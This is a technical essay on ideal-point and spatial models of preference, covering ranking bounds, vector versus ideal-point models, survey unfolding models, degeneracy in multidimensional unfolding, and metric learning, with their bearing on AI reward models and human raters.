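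One unusual rater can keep a set of rankings from fitting the model, however, so the size of the error matters more than whether they all fit. Thorburn and colleagues imagined fitting the best possible *d*-dimensional model to an existing group, then drawing one new ranking at random. The error is the Kendall tau distance between this ranking and the closest one the model allows. They concluded that the average error is at least 7% of all pairs in some cases. Their theorem applies when the existing group has at least as many different rankings as the space can represent.

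The proof has two weak steps, which skew the error estimate in opposite directions. The first overestimates how many rankings a space allows, which makes the error look too small. For ten options in the plane, it gives a limit of 13,122, when the actual number is 916. The second treats a random scatter of allowed rankings as the best case. An even scatter would leave fewer rankings far from an allowed one, so this step can make the error look too large.

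The exact count gives a sounder argument and a higher figure. Starting from any ranking of ten options, we can reach 1,717 rankings, including the original, by swapping neighbours at most five times. So 916 allowed rankings have at most 916 × 1,717 = 1,572,772 rankings within five swaps of them, which is less than half of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. Each swap changes the order of one pair, so more than half of all rankings differ from every allowed ranking on at least six pairs. Repeating this calculation for each number of swaps gives an average error of at least 5.3 pairs out of 45, or about 12%. This holds for any placement of the ten options in the plane and for any group of existing raters.

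The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of dimensions, again with ten options.

| Dimensions | Possible rankings (at most) | Minimum answers to identify one | Average misordered pairs out of 45 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 916 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 10,366 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 342,964 | 19 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 22 | 0 |

Each extra dimension reduces the unavoidable error but requires more questions. No model can escape this trade-off when preferences are arbitrary. If all 3,628,800 rankings were equally likely, no model could reliably identify a rater's ranking from ten answers.

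Real preferences are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If most people's rankings fall in or near the 916 cells, a model in the plane will do much better than the table suggests. Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge this but say they do not know how a more realistic distribution would change their results. The theorem is a reason to check whether raters' preferences have the assumed geometry, but it is not evidence that they lack it.

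Kendall tau distance may also exaggerate the practical harm if only the top of the ranking matters. A model can always get a rater's favourite right by placing her ideal point on that option. Thorburn and colleagues suggest that it might also order her other top choices correctly, even when it cannot represent the whole ranking.

### Other ways to measure distance

*City-block distance* is an alternative to straight-line distance that adds up the differences on each coordinate, like the length of a walk through a grid of streets. Elkind and colleagues suggest that it may suit politics better when the coordinates stand for independent issues. According to Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2022), in *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms*, websites that match voters with parties typically use city-block distance when they have many dimensions and straight-line distance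 when they have few.

City-block distance bends the boundaries between options. For options at (0, 0) and (4, 2), the boundary runs straight down to (1, 2), turns diagonally to (3, 0), and continues straight down. Above and below the diagonal part, moving the rater's ideal point up or down changes its distance from both options equally, so only its horizontal position affects the choice.

With straight-line distance, if two raters have the same ranking, anyone located directly between them has it too. This can fail with city-block distance, so a cell, the set of locations that produce the same ranking, can be non-convex.

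The set of possible rankings also changes, but its size changes little. Escoffier and colleagues prove that four options in the plane allow up to 19 rankings with city-block distance, one more than with straight-line distance. As the number of options *n* increases, both maximums grow in proportion to *n*⁴, so the minimum number of questions is about the same.

Each distance allows some sets of rankings that the other rules out. Escoffier and colleagues give a set of nine rankings that fits in the plane only with city-block distance. But with that distance, at most four options in the plane can be anybody's least favourite, or 2<sup>*d*</sup> in *d* dimensions. Straight-line distance has no such limit, because the options can lie on a circle, where each is the least favourite of a rater on the opposite side.

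Raters may also disagree about how much each coordinate matters. A rater at (0, 0) is equally far from options at (1, 2) and (2, 1). If she cares twice as much about the first coordinate, her weighted distances are about 2.8 and 4.1, and she prefers the first option. Her boundary is still a straight line through the midpoint of the segment between the options, but it is no longer perpendicular to that segment.

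Carbonero and colleagues point out that when all raters share the same weights, stretching the axes turns weighted distance into ordinary distance, so the number of possible rankings stays the same. Researchers can sometimes estimate the right amount of stretching from data.

When the weights differ between raters, no single stretching of the axes works for all of them. In the plane, each rater then has three unknowns instead of two: the two coordinates of her ideal point and the ratio of her weights. Each comparison is still a linear inequality after a suitable change of variables, but the number of possible rankings can now grow as fast as *n*⁶, as it does in three dimensions with equal weights. If a questioner wrongly assumes equal weights, there may be no ideal point that fits all of a rater's answers, even when she is perfectly consistent.

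## How ideal points differ from models in which more is better

A rater compares answers of 100, 220 and 600 words to the same question. She likes the 220-word answer best, then the 100-word answer, then the 600-word one. An ideal point at 200 words explains this ranking, because the answers, in order of preference, are 20, 100 and 400 words away from it. So does any ideal point between 160 (the midpoint of the two shorter answers) and 350 (the midpoint of the shortest and the longest).

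The main alternative to the ideal-point model is the *vector model*, in which each rater has a preferred direction and likes an option more the farther it lies in that direction, so no amount is best. *VIPSCAL* (Van Deun, Groenen and Delbeke, 2005) describes this principle as "the more, the better". A line has only two directions, so a rater who follows this model must rank the 100-, 220- and 600-word answers from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest, and cannot put the 220-word answer first.

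With several coordinates, the direction is a list of weights *w*, and the rater's utility for option *x* is the weighted sum *w*·*x*. For example, she might want more detail and less length, and would trade one for the other at a constant rate however much of each she already had. With two coordinates, the options she likes equally well lie on a straight line, whereas in the ideal-point model they lie on a circle around her ideal point.

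We can tell the models apart when one option lies directly between two others. In the vector model, the middle option always comes second. In the ideal-point model, it can come first or second but never last, because no ideal point is farther from the middle option than from both of the others. A rater who prefers both the 100-word and the 600-word answer to the 220-word one fits neither model. She may want either a quick reply or a full treatment.

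In the vector model, each pair of options swaps places twice as a direction turns through a full circle in the plane, so ten options allow at most 90 rankings, compared with 916 with ideal points. The minimum number of answers needed to identify a ranking is then seven instead of ten. A short questionnaire that works well is therefore not evidence for ideal points in particular, because most of the reduction in questions comes from having few dimensions, which is also true of a vector model.

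### Expanding the squared distance

The two models are more closely related than they look. Let *u* be a rater's ideal point, and let her utility for an option be minus its squared distance from *u*. Multiplying out the square gives

$$-\|u-x\|^2 = 2u\cdot x-\|x\|^2-\|u\|^2.$$

The last term depends only on the rater, so it cancels in any comparison, as it did for the bisecting hyperplane. The corresponding term also cancels for the weighted distances that *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) uses to let qualities such as price and material interact. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) starts from this expansion when it compares distances with inner products (sums like *u*·*x*) for text.

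The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the option's coordinates minus its squared length ‖*x*‖², so an ideal-point model is a linear model with one extra, quadratic feature. If we measure the three answers in hundreds of words and the rater's ideal point is 2, an answer of *x* hundred words scores 4*x* − *x*². The 100-word answer scores 3, the 220-word answer 3.96 and the 600-word answer −12, which correctly ranks them by how close they are to 200 words. The linear part alone would rank the longest answer first.

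Engineers use this identity to make search software built for one kind of comparison do the other. *GleanVec* (2024) adds the coordinate −½‖*x*‖² to every stored item and the coordinate 1 to every query, and the largest inner product then picks out the nearest item. *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings* (2026) goes the other way. It gives each item the extra coordinate

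$$\sqrt{M^2-\|x\|^2},$$

where *M* is at least as large as the longest item's length, and gives each query a zero there. All the items then lie on a sphere, and the nearest one is the one with the largest inner product. So any vector model is also an ideal-point model with one more dimension. Asking whether raters have directions or ideal points makes little sense until we have said how many dimensions there are, and what they are.

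If all the options already have the same length, ‖*x*‖² cancels too, and the models give identical rankings without an extra coordinate. AI developers often meet this condition by scaling embeddings to length one. You also can't tell from a method's name which model it uses. For example, *SynthesizeMe!* (2025) implements the "ideal point" of PAL as an inner product.

### An ideal point far away

We can also estimate the weight on the quadratic feature from the data. Suppose utility is *w*·*x* + *c*‖*x*‖². If *c* is negative, the rater has an ideal point at −*w*/(2*c*). If *c* is positive, that point is her least favorite, and she likes options more the farther they are from it. As a negative *c* approaches zero, the ideal point moves to infinity, and at zero she has only a preferred direction, *w*.

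Psychologists have often described the vector model, in which more is always better, as an ideal-point model with the ideal points at infinity. This is true in the limit, but an ideal point can be very far away and still give different preferences. Suppose answer A has detail 4 and warmth 4, while answer B has detail 6 and warmth 2.1. A rater who wants as much of both as possible and weights them equally prefers B, with a total of 8.1 against 8. A rater with an ideal point at (20, 20) also wants far more of both than either answer offers, but she prefers A. Her ideal point would have to move past (42, 42) before she switched to B. When two answers have nearly equal totals, a distant ideal point like hers favours the more balanced one.

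Van Deun and colleagues met this problem when they reanalysed the rankings that 39 members of a university's staff had given to ten psychology journals. Their program could represent each person by either an ideal point or a direction. They expected it to turn the most distant ideal points into directions, but several remained ideal points. For one of these people, replacing the point with a direction would have reversed the order within two pairs of journals.

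### Testing for a best amount

When researchers know the options' coordinates in advance, they can test whether the quadratic terms are worth including. Cooper and Nakanishi (1983) did this in *Two logit models for external analysis of preferences*, using two older sets of paired comparisons and giving each coordinate its own squared term.

One test of the two models used data from 143 salaried men who had compared nine pay plans that differed in salary, holidays and retirement contributions. The vector model explained 83% of the variance and the ideal-point model 88%, a gain that fell just short of statistical significance. The other test used data from people who had tasted canned green beans with 16 combinations of salt and sugar in the brine. Here the vector model explained 24% and the ideal-point model 40%, a highly significant difference. As expected, people wanted more pay without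 limit but not more salt, and ordinary paired comparisons were enough to show this difference. However, both tests pooled many people's choices, so they don't show how many individuals had a best amount.

The comparison is harder when the researcher has to estimate the options' positions from the same preferences. Van Deun and colleagues fitted several models to rankings of 15 breakfast foods by 21 business students and their wives. From a carefully chosen starting arrangement, the ideal-point model ordered 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 68% for the direction model and 76% for a mixture of the two. From random starts, the ideal-point model ordered 68% correctly, about 1 percentage point less than the direction model. Even from the better start, the direction model did better on the correlation-based measure that the program was minimising. I read this as weak evidence for ideal points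 in breakfast foods, and as a warning that a model may fit poorly because the search missed its best solution.

### Agreement that rises and agreement that peaks

Psychologists have long argued about the same difference in questionnaires that ask people whether they agree with a statement. In the 1920s, Thurstone thought people agree with statements close to their own position. His method required judges to place every statement on a scale beforehand. In 1932, Rensis Likert introduced the simpler method that most questionnaires still use. People rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher reverses the scores of statements worded in the opposite direction, then adds up all the scores. Tay and Ng explain in *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (2018) that this method works only if the researcher leaves out statements from the middle of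 the scale.

Likert's method assumes that agreement keeps rising with the trait, as the chance of a right answer in a mathematics test keeps rising with ability. A simple model of this kind makes the probability of agreement

$$P(\text{agree})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta}},$$

where *δ* is the person's position minus the statement's. (A fuller version also lets some statements separate people more sharply than others.)

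In Thurstone's tradition, agreement peaks where the person and the statement coincide. The most popular model of this kind is the *generalized graded unfolding model* (GGUM), which James Roberts and colleagues published in 2000. It starts from the observation that people can reject a moderate statement for opposite reasons. Someone may find a proposal on immigration too generous, and someone else may find it too harsh. The model therefore assumes four hidden answers behind a plain yes or no. In order of the person's position, they are disagreeing from below, agreeing from below, agreeing from above and disagreeing from above. These are the four terms in the denominator of

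$$P(\text{agree})=\frac{c\,e^{\delta}+c\,e^{2\delta}}{1+c\,e^{\delta}+c\,e^{2\delta}+e^{3\delta}},$$

where *c* sets the height of the peak. If *c* is 9, the probability of agreement is 90% for someone located exactly at the statement, 58% for someone two units away on either side and 14% at four units. A five-point rating scale has ten hidden answers instead of four.

Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010), in *75 Years After Likert*, argued that Likert's approach was misguided for attitudes and personality, because people answer such questions by comparing a statement with themselves. The choice of model can change what researchers conclude. When people agree most with the statements closest to their own position, a standard analysis that assumes agreement rises with the trait finds two dimensions where there is only one. Tay and Ng suggest that this may partly explain why many psychologists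 treat happiness and sadness as separate dimensions. People in the middle agree both that they are slightly happy and that they are slightly unhappy.

The choice of model also affects how individuals rank. In one comparison that Tay and Ng report, personality test scores from the two models correlated at about 0.98 across 2,000 people. But among the 100 people whom the peaked model scored highest, the correlation for some traits was about −0.40. An employer who hired from the top of the list would get quite different people depending on the model. This doesn't show which model is right, but Tay and Ng cite a study in which peaked scoring selected fewer employees who later left for reasons that harmed the firm.

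The best case for models in which agreement keeps rising with the trait is practical. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares point out in *Issues not to be overlooked in the dominance versus ideal point controversy*, their reply to Drasgow and colleagues, that good middle statements are hard to write. One of their examples asks people whether they own a daily organizer but struggle to keep it current, which someone without an organizer can't sensibly answer. They also show how agreement can seem to peak when it doesn't. Agreement with "I enjoy chatting quietly with a friend at a café" might peak at moderate extraversion, or it might rise steadily with two traits, introversion and warmth. The algebra above has the same ambiguity, since an extra dimension can turn one model into the other.

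Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, compared the two approaches on 2,621 Americans' ratings of ten statements about immigration. They fitted three models: one in which agreement only rises along the scale, the GGUM, and their new unfolding model. The GGUM assumes that agreement falls equally fast on both sides of the peak and that people at both extremes disagree, so it can't represent a statement that both extremes support, such as "undocumented immigration is an important issue". The new model makes neither assumption.

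Their main measure of fit, WAIC, falls when a model gives higher probability to people's actual answers and rises with the model's complexity, so lower is better. The third column of the table converts WAIC into the typical probability of the answer a person gave, which would be 20% for even guessing among the five ratings. The last column counts the pairs of statements whose observed correlation fell within the model's 95% range.

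| Model | WAIC | Typical probability of the actual answer | Correlations within range, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising agreement | 77,064 | 23.0% | 24 |
| GGUM | 69,431 | 26.6% | 24 |
| Lei and Rodriguez's model | 68,591 | 27.0% | 29 |

The peaked models clearly fit better overall, though even the best one missed 16 of the 45 correlations. They also separated Democrats from Republicans without using data on anyone's party, while the positions from the rising model seemed unrelated to party. But most of the statements came from researchers who wanted statements that people at both extremes would disagree with. One was that undocumented immigrants should get legal status only if they learn English and pay a large fine. The result therefore shows that a rising model can fail badly on statements like these, but it is little evidence of how common such statements are.

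The disagreement has narrowed somewhat. *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items*, which itself uses a rising model, accepts that peaked models are useful for social and political attitudes, where intermediate statements are often meaningful. It also says that rising models are simpler and generally work well for personality. This seems right to me, and it matters for anyone who studies AI answers, because both kinds of model fit about equally well if every option is extreme. A rater who sees only the 100-word and 220-word answers may look as if she always prefers longer answers.

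Brown and Maydeu-Olivares also cite a 2001 proof that paired comparisons cannot distinguish the two kinds of model. The ideal-point score 2*u*·*x* − ‖*x*‖² is an inner product plus a constant for each option, so a model in which more is better can reproduce it exactly if those constants are free to take any value. Cooper and Nakanishi could still tell the models apart in the green bean study because they knew beforehand how much salt was in the brine, and their vector model had no free constants.

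### When any reward model is an ideal-point model

The same freedom weakens a claim about AI training. Chen and colleagues, in proposing PAL, suggest that we can read existing Bradley–Terry reward models as ideal-point models by treating differences in reward as differences in distance. The distances are in a space that a neural network learns, and Chen and colleagues concede in a footnote that the reward is not a real distance.

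If the network may place options anywhere, this reading is always available. Take any reward *r*(*x*) on a finite list of options, and let *M* be at least as large as the highest reward. Put each option on a line at

$$g(x)=\sqrt{M-r(x)}$$

and put the rater at 0. The squared distance to each option is *M* − *r*(*x*), so the differences in squared distance are exactly the differences in reward with the sign reversed, and every choice probability stays the same. Even the rater who dislikes the middle length now fits. If her rewards for 100, 600 and 220 words are 2, 1 and 0, the answers go at 0, 1 and 1.41. The claim that she has an ideal point in some space therefore forbids nothing. Nor does it do anything for raters who disagree, since a single reward model puts all of them at 0.

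An ideal point model is testable only if we restrict how it maps options to coordinates. One way is to fix the map in advance, for example by using length in words as the only coordinate. A single rater can then refute the model by repeatedly ranking a 220-word option below both a 100-word option and a 600-word option. With more coordinates, the same test works for any option that lies directly between two others. But if there are nearly as many dimensions as options, almost any ranking may fit, even with a fixed map.

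The other way is to let the network learn the map but require all raters to share it, in a space of few dimensions. One rater's ranking can no longer refute the model, but several raters' rankings together can, for example by forming the kind of cycle that Thorburn and colleagues counted. Suppose three raters rank the answers 100, 220, 600, then 220, 600, 100, and then 600, 100, 220. No single line can produce all three rankings, whatever quality it represents and wherever the answers fall on it. Since raters make mistakes, one such cycle proves little. Refuting the model would require the raters to give the same rankings when asked again, or cycles to be more common than the raters' error rate could explain.

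Sharing a map among many raters also has limited benefit if each rater answers only a few questions. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, studied raters who share an unknown way of weighting the coordinates. They proved that, in general, if each rater answers too few questions relative to the number of dimensions, the answers provide no information about the weighting, even with infinitely many raters. This is because each rater's ideal point is also unknown, and if there are no more questions than dimensions and no redundancy among the questions, some ideal point fits any set of answers under any weighting. Thus no number of people making fifty comparisons each could refute an embedding with a thousand coordinates. Wang and colleagues show that the weighting can still be learned if the options lie in suitable low-dimensional subspaces.

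The fairest way to compare the two models is to learn the map from some raters and options, hold it fixed, and predict how new raters choose among new options. If ideal points predict these choices no better than directions in the same space, along which more is always better, there is no reason to believe that raters have a best amount.

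## Where the positions of the options come from

An algorithm that finds a rater's ideal point from a handful of answers needs the options' positions before the first question. Papers on adaptive querying usually don't count the work of finding these positions. Jamieson and Nowak count only the questions put to the rater, and Xu and Davenport assume that the options' coordinates are fixed and known, "as in a mature recommendation system". Researchers get the coordinates from judgements of similarity, from the preferences of many earlier raters, or from measured features of the options.

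### Asking which options are alike

In the household-cleaner example, a researcher could ask people whether B, the refusal with a reason, is more like A, the flat refusal, or D, the answer in general terms. This kind of question is called a *triplet*. If someone picks A, B lies on A's side of the bisecting hyperplane between A and D. The geometry is the same as for a paired comparison, with B in place of the rater's ideal point.

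*Non-metric multidimensional scaling*, also called *ordinal embedding*, finds coordinates that agree with many such answers. Roger Shepard published a computer method for it in 1962, and in 1964 Joseph Kruskal gave it a firmer basis by defining a measure of misfit to minimise. The computer starts with a trial arrangement of points, checks the distances against the answers and moves the points to reduce the misfit, until no small move reduces it further.

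A hundred options form 485,100 triplets. According to *Boosting for Comparison-Based Learning* (2018), if the researcher doesn't choose the triplets adaptively, recovering an arrangement of *n* options exactly can take on the order of *n*³ answers in the worst case, which is essentially all of them. Predicting most of the answers takes far fewer, because 100 points in a plane have only 200 coordinates. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) proved a limit on the prediction error from random triplets with noisy answers. To keep that limit constant, the number of answers must grow like *dn* log *n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. In simulations, *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019) found that accuracy held steady with about 3*n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* answers, which is roughly 2,000 for 100 options.

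At the earlier rates of $1.30 and one minute per answer, the 2,000 answers for this map would cost $2,600 and take 33 hours. That is about 80 times the minimum of 24 answers needed to identify one rater's ranking in the plane. But the researcher pays for the map only once and can divide the work among many people. Sorting 100 options takes up to 573 comparisons per rater, so it is cheaper if there is only one rater. With more raters, the map would pay for itself by the fifth, even if a geometric method needed 100 answers from each.

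This calculation assumes a fixed set of options. AI systems produce new answers to every request, and at the same rate, each new answer would need about 20 more similarity judgements.

A map built from similarity may also predict preferences poorly. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) used data from 48 people who had compared every pair of 37 colours. The colours have coordinates in a standard space with axes for lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow, designed so that equal distances look like equal differences. The researchers predicted people's choices with ideal points in this space, once with its ordinary distance and once with a distance fitted to the choices. The ordinary distance did markedly worse, so people apparently judge how much they like colours differently from how they judge how alike colours are.

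In this case the map had useful dimensions with the wrong weights, which a researcher can correct. A missing dimension is worse. If the judges think two answers are alike because they cover the same topic at the same length, the answers will end up almost on top of each other, even if one of them recommends what the other warns against. No ideal point and no reweighting can then explain why a rater strongly prefers one of them. (The coordinates that language models assign to text have a related weakness with opposing opinions.)

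### Positions from preferences alone

*Multidimensional unfolding* avoids this mismatch by starting from preferences. Like Coombs's method on the line, it places raters and options together, using only the raters' rankings. It looks for ideal points *u<sub>i</sub>* and option positions *x<sub>j</sub>* that minimise a loss called *stress*, which in its basic form is

$$\sum_i\sum_j\left(\hat d_{ij}-\|u_i-x_j\|\right)^2.$$

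Here $\hat d_{ij}$ is a target for the distance between rater *i* and option *j*. The rankings give no distances, so the computer has to calculate the targets as well as the positions. A rater's targets can be any numbers that never put a less preferred option closer than a more preferred one. The computer alternates between finding the best targets for the current positions and moving the points so that their distances are closer to those targets.

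This takes a lot of data. If 40 raters each sorted 100 options, they would make up to 23,000 comparisons, more than ten times as many as the similarity map needed. Raters can skip some options because the software can ignore missing entries, but the researcher still needs many raters before the map is useful for questioning a new one.

The larger problem is that the loss can be zero whatever the rankings were. This happens when every target is 1, all the options are at one point, and all the raters are at another point one unit away, because every distance then equals its target. Researchers call such a solution *degenerate*. Another example is the circle of options with every rater at its centre, described earlier. Forbidding tied targets wouldn't help, because targets of 1, 1.0001 and 1.0002 are in strict order and still give a loss of almost zero.

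Busing (2010), in *Advances in multidimensional unfolding*, traces four decades of attempts to avoid degenerate solutions, in which a rater's distances to the options are all equal. Edward Roskam in 1968, and Kruskal and Douglas Carroll in 1969, proposed dividing each rater's loss by the variance of that rater's distances, which is zero when the distances are all equal. Kruskal and Carroll hoped that their method would work on some real data, "even though we do not have such examples". Nearly degenerate solutions kept appearing. Willem Heiser suspected that researchers had obtained the sensible-looking maps in print only because they stopped their computers too early.

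Dividing the loss by the variance fails because both can shrink at the same rate. Suppose a rater's distances differ from one another by amounts proportional to a small number *ε*. The loss can then be as small as a multiple of *ε*², and the variance is also a multiple of *ε*². Their ratio stays about the same as *ε* shrinks, so it does not penalize a nearly degenerate map.

Busing proves that exactly degenerate solutions exist if and only if the method is allowed to add a constant to all the targets. One remedy is to forbid this, for example by fixing the favourite's distance at zero and choosing the other targets in advance. But the researcher then has to make up the distances that Coombs wanted to derive from the rankings.

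Busing, Groenen and Heiser (2005), in *Avoiding Degeneracy in Multidimensional Unfolding by Penalizing on the Coefficient of Variation*, kept the targets free and changed the penalty. The coefficient of variation, *υ*, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The targets 1, 2, 3 and the targets 101, 102, 103 have the same variance, but their coefficients are 0.41 and 0.008. The new loss is

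$$(\text{stress})^{\lambda}\left(1+\frac{\omega}{\upsilon^2}\right).$$

With *ω* at 0.5, the factor in brackets is 4 for the first set of targets and about 7,800 for the second. The exponent *λ* matters as much as the choice of *υ*. If *λ* is 1, the stress shrinks like *ε*² while the penalty grows like 1/*ε*², and they cancel as before. If *λ* is ½, the stress term shrinks like *ε*, so the penalty grows faster than the stress term shrinks.

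Busing and his colleagues tested this on simulated rankings. When the data contained no errors and each rater had separate targets, a *λ* of ½ recovered the true arrangement from 97% or 98% of random starts. With noisy data, a weak penalty again allowed degenerate maps, and a very strong one spaced the targets evenly, imposing distances that the rankings don't contain.

Busing also compared five programs on the breakfast-food rankings described earlier. The last column of the table shows Shepard's rough index of how many of the distances clearly differ from one another.

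| Program | Variance explained | Distinct distances |
|---|---|---|
| ALSCAL | 3% | 9% |
| KYST (divides by the variance) | 83% | 49% |
| GENFOLD (imitated by Busing) | 100% | 5% |
| NEWFOLD (chooses targets in advance) | 48% | 74% |
| PREFSCAL (the new penalty) | 81% | 75% |

GENFOLD explained all of the variance with a map in which each person was equally far from every food, so a researcher who looked only at the fit would have chosen the worst map. KYST's map looked reasonable, but it gave 15 of the 42 people almost equal targets for all 15 foods. PREFSCAL did best overall, and one can read its map as running from soft to hard bread in one direction and from fattening to non-fat food in the other.

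This is good evidence that the penalty prevents the known failures, but weaker evidence that the resulting map is right. Busing wrote PREFSCAL, the field has judged its methods by these same breakfast rankings for decades, and neither column measures how well a map predicts a new person's choices. The penalty has nevertheless become common practice. *smacof Version 2*, a guide to a free statistics package, describes it as part of the package's unfolding function. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), which uses unfolding to map how different analyses rank competing methods, recommends the penalty.

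Nearly degenerate maps can still contain information. Van Deun, Groenen and colleagues (2005) argue in *Interpreting degenerate solutions in unfolding by use of the vector model* that these maps often fit well and only need a different reading. In one common type, a few raters lie far from a tight cluster of everything else. The order of such a rater's distances to the options depends almost entirely on direction, so she in effect follows a vector model. In another type, the options lie on a circle, all the same distance from the centre, and we saw that ideal points and directions then give identical rankings. An unfolding program can therefore return "ideal points" for raters who have no best amount of anything.

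### What preferences cannot determine

Even a perfect set of rankings doesn't determine the map's orientation, position or scale. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole map keeps every distance the same, and enlarging it keeps the distances in the same order. This doesn't cause problems for a questioner, because the bisecting hyperplanes and the ideal points move together. But the axes have no meaning of their own, so the labels on the breakfast map are an interpretation, and a researcher with maps from two groups of raters has to align them before comparing them.

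With only a few options, the positions can vary more than this. In the earlier example, two different spacings of four options gave the same seven rankings. For embeddings built from comparisons of distances, Arias-Castro (2015) proves in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* that this extra freedom disappears as the number of items grows, and gives rates at which this happens.

Researchers also have to record who gave which answer. Suppose half of a group ranks three options ABC and the other half ranks them CBA. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would in a second group split between BAC and CAB, so pooled answers can't distinguish the two groups. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a proof by Tatli and colleagues that pooled comparisons cannot, in general, recover the distribution of rankings in a spatial model. The line is an exception when we know the options' positions, because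 the share of raters who prefer the left-hand option of a pair is the share to the left of the pair's midpoint. Estimating less than the full distribution may require less from each person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) studies how many voters it takes to estimate moments of a population's preferences, such as the average, when each voter answers only one small, random query.

### Learning how much each feature matters

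Often the options come with features that someone has already measured, such as the length of an answer or the price of a shoe. What the researcher lacks is the right way to combine them into a distance. Xu and Davenport use the *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$\|x-y\|_M^2=(x-y)^\top M\,(x-y),$$

where *M* is a symmetric table of numbers, called the *metric*. With two features whose differences are *s* and *t*, this works out as *as*² + 2*bst* + *ct*². The numbers *a* and *c* are weights for the two features, and *b* lets them interact. Someone who wants a particular material in a $50 shoe might want a different one in a $200 shoe, which ordinary distance cannot represent.

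Neither *M* nor the ideal point *u* is known, and the distance multiplies them together. Canal and colleagues deal with this by writing *v* for −2*Mu*. The difference between a rater's squared distances to options *x* and *y* is then

$$x^\top Mx-y^\top My+v^\top(x-y).$$

This is linear in *M* and *v*, so each answer gives one linear inequality, just as it does when we know the metric. Once we have *M* and *v*, we can solve for *u*.

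Xu and Davenport's earlier method was slightly different. For any given *M*, a standard least-squares formula gives the best *u*. They substituted this formula into the equations, which left a problem for *M* and the distances that a computer can solve without getting stuck in false solutions. They then calculated *u*. They also tried using each estimate in turn to improve the other. In simulations with five features, this reduced the error in the ideal point by up to nearly 60%, but it made little difference with fewer than 40 comparisons or more than 200.

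The answers determine *M* only up to a scale factor, because doubling every distance changes no choice. They determine *u* only if every direction in the space has some weight. If a rater ignores warmth, her answers don't determine her ideal amount of it, but that amount isn't needed to predict her choices.

Xu and Davenport then applied the method to PhD admissions at Georgia Tech's School of Electrical and Computer Engineering. Their sample had 33 applicants admitted with a fellowship, 33 admitted without one and 34 rejected. The researchers derived paired comparisons from these decisions instead of asking anyone to make them. They assumed that the school preferred each applicant with a fellowship to everyone in the other two groups, and each applicant admitted without one to every rejected applicant, which gave 3,333 comparisons. The features were grade average, three GRE test scores and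 a score for letters of recommendation.

| Feature | Highest possible value | Estimated ideal |
|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal | 170 | 158.1 |
| GRE quantitative | 170 | 162.5 |
| GRE writing | 6 | 4.7 |
| Grade average | 4.0 | 4.06 |
| Letters | 20.1 | 15.3 |

Taken literally, the model's result means that the school would prefer an applicant who scored 162 on the quantitative test to one who scored 170. Xu and Davenport do not believe this, and say that the best value of every feature should be the maximum. They point out that many rejected applicants had higher GRE scores than some of the fellows, presumably because the school also considered things that weren't in the data. The model could fit those rejections only by treating high scores as undesirable.

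The same could easily happen with AI answers. If long answers tend to contain more mistakes, and the map has a coordinate for length but not for accuracy, raters who want as much correct detail as possible will appear to have an ideal length. So an estimated ideal point in the middle of the range doesn't by itself show that a rater has a best amount.

The learned weights were more believable because they matched the researchers' expectation that grades, writing scores and letters would matter most. In a second set of 88 applicants, whom the school had scored from 1 to 10, the method identified over 90% of the top 22 using fewer than a fifth of the available comparisons. That could still be several hundred comparisons, so the result doesn't show that a few questions are enough.

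### Sharing a metric among raters

With *d* features, the metric contains *D* = *d*(*d* + 1)/2 separate numbers and the ideal point another *d*. For ten features, that is 65 unknowns for a single rater. Canal and colleagues showed that raters who share one metric can supply fewer measurements each. With *K* such raters, each with their own ideal point, there are *D* + *dK* unknowns in total, so each rater must supply an average of at least *d* + *D*/*K* measurements. Together, the raters must also compare at least *D* + *d* + 1 different options.

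| Features | Measurements from one rater alone | Average from each of 100 raters | Options needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.03 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 5.15 | 21 |
| 10 | 65 | 10.55 | 66 |
| 50 | 1,325 | 62.75 | 1,326 |
| 1,000 | 501,500 | 6,005 | 501,501 |

These minimums apply when each measurement gives the exact difference between two squared distances. Real raters only say which option they prefer, and sometimes get it wrong. Canal and colleagues proved that the number of such answers needed per rater for a given prediction error grows in much the same way, like *d* + *d*²/*K* apart from logarithmic factors. If only *r* combinations of the features matter, they expect this number to fall to the order of *r* when there are enough raters.

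Sharing a metric is useful only if raters weigh the features in similar ways. In the colour data, a shared metric predicted choices slightly better than separate ones when each person had answered fewer than 20 questions. With more answers, separate metrics predicted better. This suggests that these people did not all weigh the colours the same way, but that a shared metric was a reasonable approximation when data were scarce.

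The shared metric gave most of its weight to lightness, and Canal and colleagues conclude that people's preferences depend mostly on how light a colour is. But their method fits *M* and *v* separately, so the blue-to-yellow coordinate can have almost no weight in *M* and still have a large entry in *v*. A rater with those values has no best amount of blue and always prefers more of it, or always less. The metric may therefore show which features people have a best amount of, not which features matter to them. Ordinary distance gives every coordinate the same curvature, so such directional preferences might also be part of the reason it predicted so badly.

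### When each rater answers only a few questions

However many raters there are, *d* + *D*/*K* never falls below *d*, which is the exact threshold in the earlier result of Wang and colleagues. With *d* or fewer measurements per rater and options in general position, every possible metric fits the data.

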